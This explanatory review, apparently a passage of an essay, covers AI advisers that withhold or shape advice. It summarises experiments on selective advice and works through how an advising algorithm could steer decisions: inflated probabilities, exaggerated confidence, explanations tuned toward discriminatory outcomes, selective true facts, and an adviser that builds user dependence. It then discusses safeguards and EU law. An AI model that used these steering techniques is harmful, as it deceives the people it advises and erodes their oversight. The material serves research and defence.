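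| Self-rated financial expertise | People | Acceptance after constant advice | Acceptance after selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 115 | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower | 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of selective advice differed significantly between the two groups, although the fall in the second group was not significant by itself. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded, so the difference depended on how expert they believed they were. The two effects almost exactly cancel out across the whole sample because the second group is three times as large as the first. A company that tested selective advice on all its users together could therefore conclude that it made no difference.

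Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often the self-rated experts accepted advice on questions they had first answered wrongly. Before the two versions diverged, acceptance rates were similar (61% in the selective group and 57% in the constant group). Afterwards, they were 67% in the selective group and 41% in the constant group.

Constant advice also contradicted people more often, about three times over the first six questions, compared with once for selective advice. Where the selective group saw no advice, the constant group saw a recommendation to switch to a different good option, even if their own answer was already good. Some of the benefit of selective advice may therefore come from sparing experts pointless contradictions. However, Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who were contradicted more often did not accept less advice later, though they checked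 this with only 55 people.

The researchers' explanation is mental burden. An expert has to reconcile each recommendation with their existing opinion, so fewer recommendations mean less work. Someone without a firm opinion still has to solve the problem when the AI gives no advice. After the task, participants rated on a five-point scale how demanding the AI's advice had been. Self-rated experts averaged 2.6 with constant advice and 2.1 with selective advice, while the others averaged 2.8 with both.

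However, the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised acceptance among experts by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. Their statistical model finds almost no other effect of selective advice, but this doesn't show that burden explains the whole effect. The model assumes that any other effect is the same for both groups, so a rise among experts and a fall among the rest would cancel out. Participants also rated the burden after accepting or rejecting the advice, so their choice may have influenced their ratings.

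The experiment gives little support to the scarcity explanation. If rarity made advice seem better, people should have felt more confident in the recommendations they saw, but the researchers detected no increase among experts. Scarcity also doesn't explain why acceptance tended to fall among everyone else. Still, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in confidence, and the advice was hardly scarce, since the selective group received it on six of eight questions, compared with about one prediction in four in Noti and Chen's random arm.

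Hiding advice immediately lowered accuracy, because the hidden advice was always good. On questions 3 to 6, people's final answers were right 83% of the time with selective advice and 91% with constant advice. On the last two questions, self-rated experts did better in the selective group (87% against 78%). But they were already ahead before they saw the advice (71% against 65%), so the advice added 16 points in the selective group and 13 in the constant group. A real policy would try to hide mostly unhelpful advice, which should reduce this immediate loss of accuracy.

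### Requested and unrequested help

Another way to make advice selective is to let people ask for it. Giacchetta and colleagues compared this with their learned policy in two user studies, in which 272 people classified emails and 273 classified noisy photographs. Each person judged 20 items. For half of the participants, the policy chose when to show the model's advice. The others could request it up to 6 or 14 times.

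| Task | Who chose | Items with advice, small budget | Items with advice, large budget | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Policy | 6 | 14 | 80% | 91% |
| Photographs | Person | 3.7 | 6.0 | 77% | 93% |
| Emails | Policy | 5 | 9 | 82% | 85% |
| Emails | Person | 3.9 | 6.4 | 83% | 96% |

The policy had a significant advantage on photographs but not on emails, where the difference was small. But people who had to ask for advice saw much less of it. They had a reason to ask less often, since the most accurate participants won a £5 bonus and ties went to whoever had made fewer requests. On photographs, where advice usually helps, the policy may have done better because it showed more advice.

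Two of the photograph groups saw about the same amount of advice. People who could request advice up to 14 times did so 6.0 times on average and classified 81% of the photographs correctly. People who received advice on 6 photographs chosen by the policy classified 75% correctly. The researchers did not set out to make this comparison, and the two groups had different budgets, but the result suggests that people were good at noticing when they couldn't make out a photograph.

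People also mostly asked for advice on different items than the policy would have chosen. With the small budget, 31% of their requests on emails matched the policy's choices, compared with about 25% for random requests. On photographs, the share was 40%, compared with 30% for random requests.

The clearest difference on emails was that participants followed requested advice 96% of the time and unrequested advice 85% of the time. Giacchetta and colleagues connect this to psychological evidence that people prefer outcomes they produce themselves to similar outcomes from other sources. Participants also reported less trust in the system when the policy decided whether to show advice, mainly with the small budget (2.95 against 3.40 on a five-point scale). On photographs, neither adherence nor trust differed significantly.

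The gap could also arise without any dislike of unrequested advice. Suppose people's answers match the advice 95% of the time when they are unsure and 75% when they are confident. If they request advice only when they are unsure, adherence is 95%. If a policy shows the advice equally often in both situations, adherence is 85%. Giacchetta and colleagues compared adherence only on emails that the policy would have chosen, but this doesn't make the people who requested advice as confident as those who didn't. A better test would be to ask everyone whether they want help and then provide it at random.

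Lower adherence probably reduced accuracy somewhat, because the advice was right about 94% of the time on the emails the policy chose. If the model's answer had replaced the person's whenever the policy showed it, accuracy would have risen from 82% to 85%. Even that would not have been significantly higher than the 83% accuracy of people who requested advice themselves.

### Turning the advice off

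In *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026), participants could turn off an AI assistant at any time. The assistant offered advice on every decision, on a random subset, or on a subset chosen to complement the person's abilities. Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead people to turn the assistant off, and they were then slow to turn it back on, even when it would clearly have helped.

*A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication* (Mayer and Steyvers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 198 people watched moving grids and judged which column produced the most black squares. The AI was right 80% of the time, but the researchers deliberately made it annoying by adding pop-ups that forced people to wait six seconds before responding. People were more likely to turn the AI off when they had recently seen many pop-ups, and more likely to turn it back on when the decision was difficult.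 Groups with the AI gave fewer correct answers per minute than people working alone, although they could have given more if they had used it in the best possible way.

People who are interrupted with advice on easy cases may turn it off and then go without it on hard ones. Suppose advice would raise someone's accuracy on hard cases by 30 percentage points, but after too many interruptions they leave it off for ten of those cases. On average, they would get three fewer right. A policy that calculates the gain from advice separately for each case doesn't count this loss.

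*When not to help* describes a planning model that takes it into account. The model represents engagement as a number θ between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the person will follow the next piece of advice. After each decision, θ changes as follows:

- If the person saw advice but would have been right anyway, θ falls to 0.7θ.
- If the advice corrected an error, or the person made an error with or without advice, θ rises to θ + 0.3(1 − θ).
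- If the person was right without seeing advice, θ stays the same.

Five unnecessary recommendations reduce θ from 1 (full engagement) to 0.17. Suppose the person then faces an unfamiliar case that they would get right 30% of the time without advice. The advice is always correct in this model, so their chance of being right with it is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.30, or about 42%. If the system had stayed silent on the five easy cases, their chance would have been 100%.

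The system can't observe θ, the person's level of engagement. It estimates how likely each level is using only whether a case is familiar and whether the person decided correctly. It then simulates the next few decisions with and without advice, and picks the option that leads to the most correct decisions, giving nearer ones more weight. This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

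In an illustrative simulation of 100 decisions, users were right 91% of the time with the planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, the planner beat constant advice by only 3 points (86.6% against 83.6%). The lead grew to 6 points when engagement changed more slowly, so Mayer's finding about slow re-enabling is important.

With those settings, people were always right on familiar cases, so withholding advice there lost no immediate benefit. The planner also withheld advice on familiar cases when people were right on only 90% of them. The gain rule would have shown advice on those cases because the advice could have prevented some errors. Withholding it gave 82.5% accuracy overall, compared with 80.6% for constant advice. When people were right on 80% of familiar cases, the planner always gave advice.

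These results all come from simulated users, who know whether they would have been right without the advice. Their engagement also recovers after any mistake, even if the AI stays silent, whereas a real user who has turned an assistant off has to decide to turn it back on. Mayer's newer planner uses a model of how people make those decisions.

### What users infer from silence

Silence can also affect the decision at hand, and what it means depends on the adviser's policy. Suppose a doctor concludes that a scan shows no fracture, and is correct on 70% of such scans. The table shows what silence would mean under three policies.

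| The system is silent when | Chance that the doctor is right, given silence | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agrees with the doctor | 95% | Move on |
| The AI is unsure | 55% | Look again or order another test |
| The policy trusts the doctor more than the AI | 85% | Keep the answer |

The first figure is (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), assuming that the AI is right on 90% of scans and that its errors are independent of the doctor's. The other two are based on the assumption that doctors are right on 55% of the scans the AI is unsure about, and on 85% of those the policy leaves to them.

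If an AI adviser stays silent because it is uncertain, a doctor who takes the silence for agreement will feel 95% sure of an answer that has only a 55% chance of being right. The opposite mistake, taking agreement for uncertainty, leads to unnecessary tests. Silence might also mean that the system has reached its limit on advice or has stopped working.

The experiments gave people partly misleading explanations. Wolczynski and colleagues refined their instructions with 360 other people until nearly everyone understood them. But the questions without advice were chosen at random, so participants who took missing advice to mean that it would have little value were mistaken.

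Giacchetta and colleagues' system showed the message "assistance is not required" whenever the policy withheld advice. However, the policy also withheld helpful advice when the expected gain was too small for its budget. With the small budget, each participant saw the message on 15 emails, including about 4 that earlier participants had classified more accurately with advice.

The message did not always reassure people. With the small budget, participants who saw the message and then misclassified a photograph rated their confidence at 3.1 out of 7 on average. For emails, the average was 4.8, perhaps because people can see that a photograph is unclear but may not notice that an email has fooled them. No group saw a neutral message, so the study can't show how much the wording affected confidence.

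A designer could explain why the AI is withholding its advice each time, but the explanation may reveal the advice. Telling a doctor that the AI agrees with them amounts to showing its recommendation, and telling them that it is unsure reveals that the case may be difficult. The designer then needs to measure how people decide after each message.

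## How a model of reliance can be used to control decisions

A designer who can predict how people will decide after each possible message can also choose a decision first and then find the message that produces it. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, work out how far an algorithm that can only advise could control decisions in this way.

### Reporting 94% to get 80%

People tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are, and small ones as larger. Suppose an algorithm tells a loan manager that an applicant will repay with probability *n*. Xu and Dean assume that the manager acts as if the probability were

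δ*n*ᵞ / [δ*n*ᵞ + (1 − *n*)ᵞ].

The number γ measures how strongly the manager responds to differences between reports, and δ measures how favourably the manager views this kind of applicant. If both are 1, the manager takes every report at face value.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The manager raises the reported odds to the power γ and multiplies the result by δ. In Xu and Dean's example, δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, so the manager takes the square root of the odds. The applicant's true chance of repaying is 80%, or odds of 4. If the algorithm reports this, the manager acts on odds of 2, or a chance of 67%, and may turn down a good loan. To make the manager act on odds of 4, the algorithm has to report odds of 16, or a chance of 94%.

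Here the false report improves the decision, but the calculation works for any target. A designer who wanted the manager to treat the same applicant as having a 40% chance would make the algorithm report 31%. The result depends on an accurate model of the manager. If γ is really 0.7, a report of 94% makes the manager act on about 87%.

The distortion can differ between groups. In another of Xu and Dean's examples, a judge is more lenient towards women, and a female and a male defendant both deserve a decision of 0.4, where higher is more lenient. The algorithm gets the judge to decide 0.4 for both by reporting 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man.

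### When the algorithm has full control

An algorithm has full control if, for every case, some report leads the person to the decision the designer wants. Under the formula above, the algorithm has full control whenever γ is greater than zero, because reports from 0% to 100% can produce every decision from 0% to 100%.

Control fails if the designer wants a decision that no report would lead the person to make. If a judge never goes above 0.6 for a certain kind of defendant, the algorithm cannot produce a decision of 0.8. But it still has full control over this judge if the designer never wants a decision above 0.6 for such defendants.

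The designer also needs to know γ and δ. Truthful advice can be enough to learn them, without experiments that use false reports. Suppose the loan manager considers only income, while the algorithm uses many more facts. For two applicants with the same income, the algorithm truthfully reports 50% and 80%, and the manager acts as if the probabilities were 50% and 67%. As odds, the reports are 1 and 4, and the manager acts on 1 and 2. The first pair shows that δ is 1, and the second then shows that γ is 0.5.

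If the manager considers several facts, the records must vary enough to separate their effects. Real decisions are also noisy, so a designer would need many more than two records. Data collected during a period of honest operation can still be used later to manipulate decisions.

### When the person knows

Xu and Dean next consider a judge who adjusts to the algorithm and wants more lenient decisions than the algorithm's designer does. Suppose the judge wants to double the odds that each defendant will appear in court (γ is 1 and δ is 2). The table shows how the judge and the algorithm adjust to each other in turn for a defendant whose true chance of appearing is 50%.

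| Turn | Who adjusts | Algorithm's report | Judge multiplies the odds by | Judge acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | Algorithm | 33% | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | Judge | 33% | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | Algorithm | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | Judge | 20% | 8 | 67% |

Whichever side adjusted last gets its preferred decision. The reports keep falling until they are close to zero for nearly every defendant, and the judge learns almost nothing from them.

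Xu and Dean adapt a 1982 model of "cheap talk" by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to prove that exact reports can't last if both sides choose their strategies at the same time. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the designer's preferred decision.

For example, suppose defendants' true scores range evenly from 0 to 1. The designer wants each decision to equal the score, the judge wants it to be 0.1 higher, and both measure errors by their square. The most informative equilibrium then has only two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". After the first, the judge assumes an average score of 0.35 and chooses 0.45. After the second, the judge chooses 0.95.

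For a defendant with a score of 0.65, the true message leads to a decision 0.20 below the designer's target and the false one to a decision 0.30 above it, so the designer has no reason to lie. If the algorithm reported exact scores, the designer could always gain by making them slightly too low, so the judge couldn't trust them. If the judge wants decisions at least 0.25 higher than the designer does, even a choice of two messages can't convey any information.

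The equilibrium requires the judge to know what the designer wants. Xu and Dean don't model how a judge would discover the manipulation. They also assume that the algorithm's information includes the exact ideal decision, which facts the person considers, and everything the person knows.

The assumption that the person has no private information is especially important. If the loan manager acts on 67% because the applicant has just mentioned losing a job, the caution is justified, and a report of 94% would cancel out the manager's knowledge instead of correcting a bias. The manager's decisions alone aren't enough to tell whether the caution comes from knowledge or bias.

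Xu and Dean warn that secret control could lead to "accountability laundering". The designer would get the decisions it wanted, while the person who made them would remain responsible.

### Altering confidence and explanations

Experiments suggest that even a rough model of human behaviour can be enough to influence people. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, collected data from 246 people who judged paintings, city photographs, possibly sarcastic comments and people's incomes, before and after seeing advice. They trained a model to predict how people would revise their answers, then used it to find which displayed confidence level would make the final answers most accurate. The best choice was to recommend the same answer but exaggerate the confidence in it.

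In new tests, exaggerated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The advice was right about 90% of the time on these tasks, far more often than people working alone, so they gained by following it more. Exaggeration also gives wrong advice more influence, and would do harm where the advice was worse than the person's own judgement. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

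Li and Yin kept the AI's recommendation the same and changed only the explanation, which listed how much each fact or word had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. A program started with random contributions and adjusted them until a model of human behaviour predicted that the person would make the target decision. The contributions still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but they did not describe how the AI had reached it.

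In one set of tests, the targets were discriminatory. The program pushed people to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. It also pushed them to label Democratic-leaning text as biased but not Republican-leaning text, and to label text targeting white people as toxic but not text targeting black people. In the other tests, the targets came from a method that combines human and AI judgements to make more accurate decisions. Each participant made 15 decisions.

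| Task | People with standard explanations | People with discriminatory explanations | People with helpful explanations | Less fair with discriminatory explanations? | More accurate with helpful explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 151 | 82 | 77 | Yes | Yes |
| Reoffending | 160 | 92 | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| Biased text | 119 | 71 | 69 | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic text | 173 | 65 | 46 | Marginally (*p* < 0.1) | No |

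The helpful explanations may have failed on toxic text because people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The evidence on fairness is less uniform than it appears in the table. Li and Yin compared false positives and false negatives between groups, but report a wider gap on only one of the two in each task. They also adjusted for trust in the AI, which participants reported only after seeing the explanations.

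Participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. Their trust in the AI and their ratings of how transparent, useful and understandable the explanations were did not differ significantly from those of people who saw standard explanations. But each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found a similar result when an AI tailored its arguments to each participant's circumstances. The share of participants who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, even though the recommendation and evidence stayed the same. None of seven ratings of the AI changed detectably, so a company that monitored only users' ratings could miss a large effect on their decisions.

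### Offsetting another adviser's error

People may also get advice from other sources. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) considers an adviser, such as an employer's system, that can predict what a person's own AI assistant will recommend. If the assistant's figure is too high, the adviser can offset it by recommending one that is too low.

The adviser's best figure depends on whether the person will also consult the assistant, which the adviser doesn't know. Suppose the person's first estimate is correct, but they average it with every figure they receive, and the assistant's figure is 60 too high. If they are certain to consult the assistant, the adviser's best figure is 60 too low, because the two errors cancel. If the chance is 50%, the best figure is about 18 too low. The final estimate is then about 14 too high if the person consults the assistant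 and about 9 too low if they don't, an error that honest advice would not have caused.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simpler policy on 69 people in a university course, who played city managers forecasting quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. Participants made a first forecast, saw figures labelled as coming from the city's AI and a personal AI, and then made a final forecast. The researchers had set all the figures in advance. In the counteracting rounds, the city AI's figure was

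2 × true answer − personal AI's figure.

If the true answer was 500 and the personal AI's figure was 560, the city AI's figure was 440, so the average of the two was exactly right. The researchers didn't tell participants about this policy.

But in earlier rounds with both AIs, people gave a weight of 35% to their first forecast, 37% to the city AI and 28% to the personal AI, rather than simply averaging the two figures. With these weights, someone who started at 540 would end at about 509, and someone who started at 450 at about 477.

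The average error was 24.9 with counteracting advice and 30.3 with unadjusted advice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the experiment doesn't establish that counteraction helped. The policy calculated the city AI's figure using the true answer, which a real adviser would not have.

### Steering with true statements

A system can also steer people without showing them anything false. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that choose which true facts to show someone who can't consider them all. A naive reader takes the facts at face value, while a sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose them.

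Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, in which case selecting which facts to show can help. In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes, ten well-chosen facts led to better estimates than all 43. But they point out that a designer with other aims could deceive readers by leaving out the most relevant facts.

Suppose each loan applicant has five facts, each equally likely to be good or bad, and a system can show only two of them. One applicant has two good facts and three bad ones. A naive reader who sees the two good facts expects half of the other three to be good, for a total of 3.5 good facts. If the system shows two of the bad facts instead, the reader expects only 1.5. A sophisticated reader who sees the two good facts, and knows that the system shows two good facts whenever it can, expects about 2.9.

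An advising policy can also control decisions by choosing which recommendations to show. Suppose a loan officer and an AI would each approve 50 of 100 applicants. They disagree about 40 applicants, 20 in each direction, and the AI is right in 60% of these cases. When the officer sees a recommendation that contradicts their own judgment, they adopt it half the time, whether it is right or wrong.

| What the system shows | Loans approved | Change in correct decisions |
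|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Every recommendation | 50 | +4 |
| Only recommendations to approve | 60 | +2 |
| Only recommendations to reject | 40 | +2 |

A lender that earned a fee on every loan could show only recommendations to approve. The officer would approve ten more loans and still decide more accurately than without the AI, so a comparison with unassisted decisions would not reveal the problem. If the lender could predict the officer's decisions, it could also show recommendations to reject applicants whom the officer would reject anyway. This would make the selection harder to spot without changing the result.

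If an officer knew that the system showed only recommendations to approve, they would take silence as a recommendation to reject, and the effect would shrink. But knowing the rule doesn't always protect people. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) studies a model in which the sender can influence the decision even though the receiver knows the sender's disclosure policy and reasons perfectly. The sender commits to the policy in advance, unlike in cheap talk, so the receiver can trust the messages.

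*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) applies this idea to people who know something the algorithm doesn't. In one example, a social worker investigates too few reports of child maltreatment. Suppose the agency wants to investigate any report with more than a 20% chance of maltreatment, but its social workers investigate only at 50% or above. Their own evidence either triples the odds of maltreatment or cuts them to a third.

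Of 1,000 reports, the algorithm gives 500 a 50% chance of maltreatment, and the agency investigates these automatically. It gives the other 500 a 20% chance, and the agency lets workers decide whether to investigate them. Even worrying evidence raises that chance only to 43%, so the workers investigate none of these reports and miss 100 cases.

Suppose the agency moves 100 randomly chosen reports from the first group to the second and tells the workers only the new average, 25%. Worrying evidence raises this to 50%, just enough for the workers to investigate. The number of missed cases falls to about 38, while unnecessary investigations rise from 250 to about 313. Even if the workers know exactly what the agency has done, the less informative score leads them closer to the decisions the agency wants.

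Withholding advice can also influence people when nobody intends it to. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat them. An AI made separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For one group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message was not an opinion about the patient.

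For the conditions with hidden predictions, the clinicians failed to give a necessary treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The rate of unnecessary treatment barely changed (41% against 40%). All the clinicians worked without AI first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference. But if hiding predictions does lead to less treatment, a hospital could exploit the effect to cut spending without displaying a false prediction.

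## Telling informing from steering, and the proposed safeguards

A hospital might hide the same prediction from a doctor whether it wants to cut spending or prevent mistakes, so a single screen doesn't show why the prediction was hidden. Four questions help distinguish informing from steering. Do the person's beliefs become more accurate? Would they endorse the policy if they knew about it? Can they still get the advice on request? Whose goal does the policy serve?

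### Four tests and three policies

The table applies these tests to three reasons for hiding advice.

| Test | It is likely to mislead | The person needs practice | The person would disapprove of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate beliefs | Yes, if the predictions are good | Perhaps later, but not now | Only by chance |
| Endorsement | Probably | Yes, if they want to learn | Perhaps for code, hardly for diagnoses |
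| Advice on request | Easy to allow | Best allowed after they answer | Easy to allow |
| Whose goal | The person's, if they want accuracy | The trainee's or the employer's | Mainly the company's |

Accuracy is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on what the policy is compared with. The loan officer who saw only recommendations to approve made more correct decisions than without the AI, even though the lender was steering them. Showing every recommendation would have produced twice the improvement. A policy should therefore have to outperform both the other ways of giving advice and giving no advice.

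Hiding bad advice can also lead people to overestimate the AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a policy hides 25 recommendations, 15 of them wrong. The user sees 75 recommendations, of which 70 are right, and may conclude that the AI is right 93% of the time. This could do harm if they later use the AI without the policy.

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) provides some evidence on endorsement from a field study in which 305 participants considered 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism from AI but consistently resisted systems that acted entirely on their own. However, people who accept these scenarios might not endorse a rule that hides advice from them in their own jobs, and a judge might endorse a policy that defendants would reject. A policy that stops working once people know about it probably relied on their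 ignorance. But a policy that still works after disclosure can also steer people, as in the example of the social workers who knew exactly how their agency had blurred the risk scores.

With access on request, the adviser stays silent by default, but the person can still ask for its advice. This helps only people who realise they need advice, and someone who has fallen for a fraudulent email has no reason to ask. Strict prediction sets restrict people more, because the expert can't choose an answer that the set excludes.

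An auditor can check whose goal a policy serves by looking at what it was rewarded for in training. Noti and Chen argue that their policy fits the decision-maker's objective because it shows advice only when it predicts that the algorithm is more accurate than the decision-maker. But their policy reduced false alarms while increasing missed violations, and no participant chose that trade-off.

The goal and endorsement tests together are the most informative. Hiding misleading advice can pass both, and so can hiding advice from a trainee who has agreed to practise without it. Hiding advice to raise approval is harder to defend, though how much harm it does depends on the task. A programmer loses little when an assistant hides code they would have rejected for good reason, but a doctor who sees only the diagnoses they already agree with misses any advice that would have corrected a mistake.

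### Withholding information for someone's own good

Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, for their own good as a thinker. Secretly withholding misleading advice from a user would be an example.

In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman rejected the common view that anyone who controls the evidence on a question should give all of it to the person who has to decide. Courts, for instance, keep some evidence about a defendant's past from juries because jurors might give it too much weight. Goldman accepted that the case for such control depends on who exercises it, how far it extends and what rights people have.

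In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives a reason not to leave the choice to the person. People overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should use advice and reasoning aids but not why they should themselves. The loan specialists who trusted their own impressions over a more accurate AI fit this description. If Ahlstrom-Vij is right, the endorsement test is least reliable for the people who most need help. But overconfidence is at least as often a reason to press advice on people as to hide it.

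Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, objects that pieces of evidence interact, so hiding something that would mislead a person on one question can distort their reasoning on another. The paternalist therefore needs an unusually strong grasp of the whole situation. One such spillover occurs when a user sees only the AI's better advice and overestimates the AI as a result.

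Unlike most paternalists, the designer of an advising policy can run a trial to find out whether hiding advice helps. But the policy must predict how people will decide, often without the information those people have. For example, a system that hides a risk score from a judge has no access to what the defendant said in court.

Other critics deny that anyone has the authority to interfere with another adult's inquiry, even when doing so would help. By contrast, the book chapter *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media* argues that, in the case of algorithms in the media, respect for freedom and autonomy demands some paternalistic remedies.

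Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Goldman judged interference by whether it led to true beliefs. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* is broadly sympathetic to Goldman but argues that some epistemic achievements besides true belief also have special value. If understanding is one of them, a system could be justified in hiding an answer from a trainee to help them understand, even if they make more mistakes today as a result.

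Much of the dispute disappears if the user agrees to the policy in advance, because interference is paternalistic only when the person isn't consulted. For example, a doctor who turns on a setting that hides weak advice has chosen to use that tool, unlike a doctor whose hospital turns it on secretly.

### An adviser that builds reliance

Consent at the start means less if the system later changes how much the person depends on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round, it becomes

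(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades.

In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that flatters the person or encourages dependence. The second kind of answer lowers immediate approval by *c*. But approval also rises by αε, because people who already rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly.

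In Oberman's example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. Each round counts 95% as much as the one before. If reliance starts at zero, an adviser that sends one dependence-building message loses 0.1 now and gains 0.01 in every later round. After discounting, those gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round session, so the best strategy is always to give the helpful answer. In a 16-round session, they total about 0.102, which is more than the initial loss, so the adviser does better by building dependence.

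If the session has no limit, the adviser's best strategy with these numbers is to build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time, and then stop. If each round counts 99% as much as the one before, reliance reaches about 90%. The reward for approval is the same in every case, so a developer who tested the adviser only in short sessions could miss the problem. Certifying low reliance at launch doesn't help either, because the messages then raise it.

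One of the two safeguards Oberman considers is a cap on influence, which limits ε whatever the adviser does. In the simplest example, a person deciding alone would always choose a valuable task, but the adviser pushes a worthless one. A 10% cap guarantees the person at least 90% of the value in each round, but the adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap. The general guarantee is much weaker when decisions have lasting effects. If each round counts 95% as much as the one before, that guarantee is useless unless the cap is below 5%.

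A memory reset ends the relationship after a fixed number of rounds and starts a new one. In the example, resetting every 15 rounds removes the incentive to build dependence. However, this result assumes that the reset returns the person's reliance to zero, and clearing the software's memory doesn't change the person's habits. A reset also gives little protection to someone who trusts the adviser heavily from the start of each session.

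Caps and resets don't repair damage from advice people have already followed. Suppose an adviser recommends an irreversible mistake in every round and a cap holds compliance at 10%. The chance that the person has avoided the mistake after 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The safeguards also don't restore skills people lose through disuse, an effect the model leaves out.

This result is theoretical and uses no data from real users. It assumes that reliance raises approval, and it ignores people who use advice to form a different plan. But the incentive could easily arise in an advising policy. A system that was rewarded whenever users accepted its advice could hide every recommendation they would dispute, appear always right, and so lead them to check it less.

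### What the practical safeguards can do

Training the risk algorithm separately from the advising policy, as Noti and Chen did, removes the incentive to distort the estimates but doesn't prevent one-sided selection of which advice to show. A lender could use undistorted estimates and still show only the recommendations to approve.

Telling users the rule for showing advice lets them allow for such selection. The judge in Xu and Dean's model received vaguer advice only because the designer and the judge wanted different decisions. Disclosing the rule should therefore have little downside when the designer and user share the same goals, and a designer's refusal to disclose it is a reason for suspicion. Noti and Chen acknowledge that their experiment didn't address transparency beyond a general explanation of the algorithm.

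If users can request the hidden advice after answering, they can see how often it would have helped and so check the rule for when to show it. Trainees also still get the practice of answering alone.

In a random audit, the system shows or hides advice at random in a small share of cases instead of following its policy, as in Noti and Chen's random arm. Detecting small effects on accuracy requires a large audit. If people are right about 75% of the time, measuring the effect of advice to within 2 percentage points takes about 7,200 cases. One-sided steering can be easier to detect. In the lending example, selective display raised approvals from 50% to 60%. An audit of 1,000 applications, half under the lender's policy and half with every recommendation shown, would usually reveal a difference that large.

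An audit involves showing some advice that the policy predicts will do harm, so in a hospital it might be acceptable only on practice cases.

Logging withheld advice puts nobody at risk, but it protects people only if someone independent of the designer reads the logs. For each case, the log should record the AI's recommendation, whether the person saw it, the predicted effect and the final decision. The lender's log would contain 20 hidden recommendations to reject applicants whom the officer approved, and none to approve applicants whom the officer rejected. The log would also help to assign responsibility, for example by showing that the system had hidden a warning about a cancer that the doctor then missed.

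### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the factors in judging harm include its severity, scale and reversibility. The law firm Wiggin says the line between manipulation and lawful persuasion depends partly on transparency, the user's consent and whether the design undermines autonomy.

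A policy that withholds misleading advice, and is open about doing so, is therefore unlikely to break the ban. A secret policy that steered loan officers into approving loans that borrowers couldn't repay might break it, because harm to the borrowers counts. It is less clear whether the ban covers secret influence meant to help. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) suggests that the guidelines could be read as permitting it when nobody intends harm. Relying on that reading would be risky, since the ban also covers effects that are reasonably likely to cause harm.

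The Act's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring, exam scoring and software that sorts job applications. According to the Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it in a particular case.

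These rules don't explicitly require the system to show every recommendation. But a loan officer who doesn't know why the screen is blank can hardly interpret it correctly, so a lender would probably have to explain when the system withholds advice and what a blank screen means. A strict prediction set would need an override so that the expert could disregard it.

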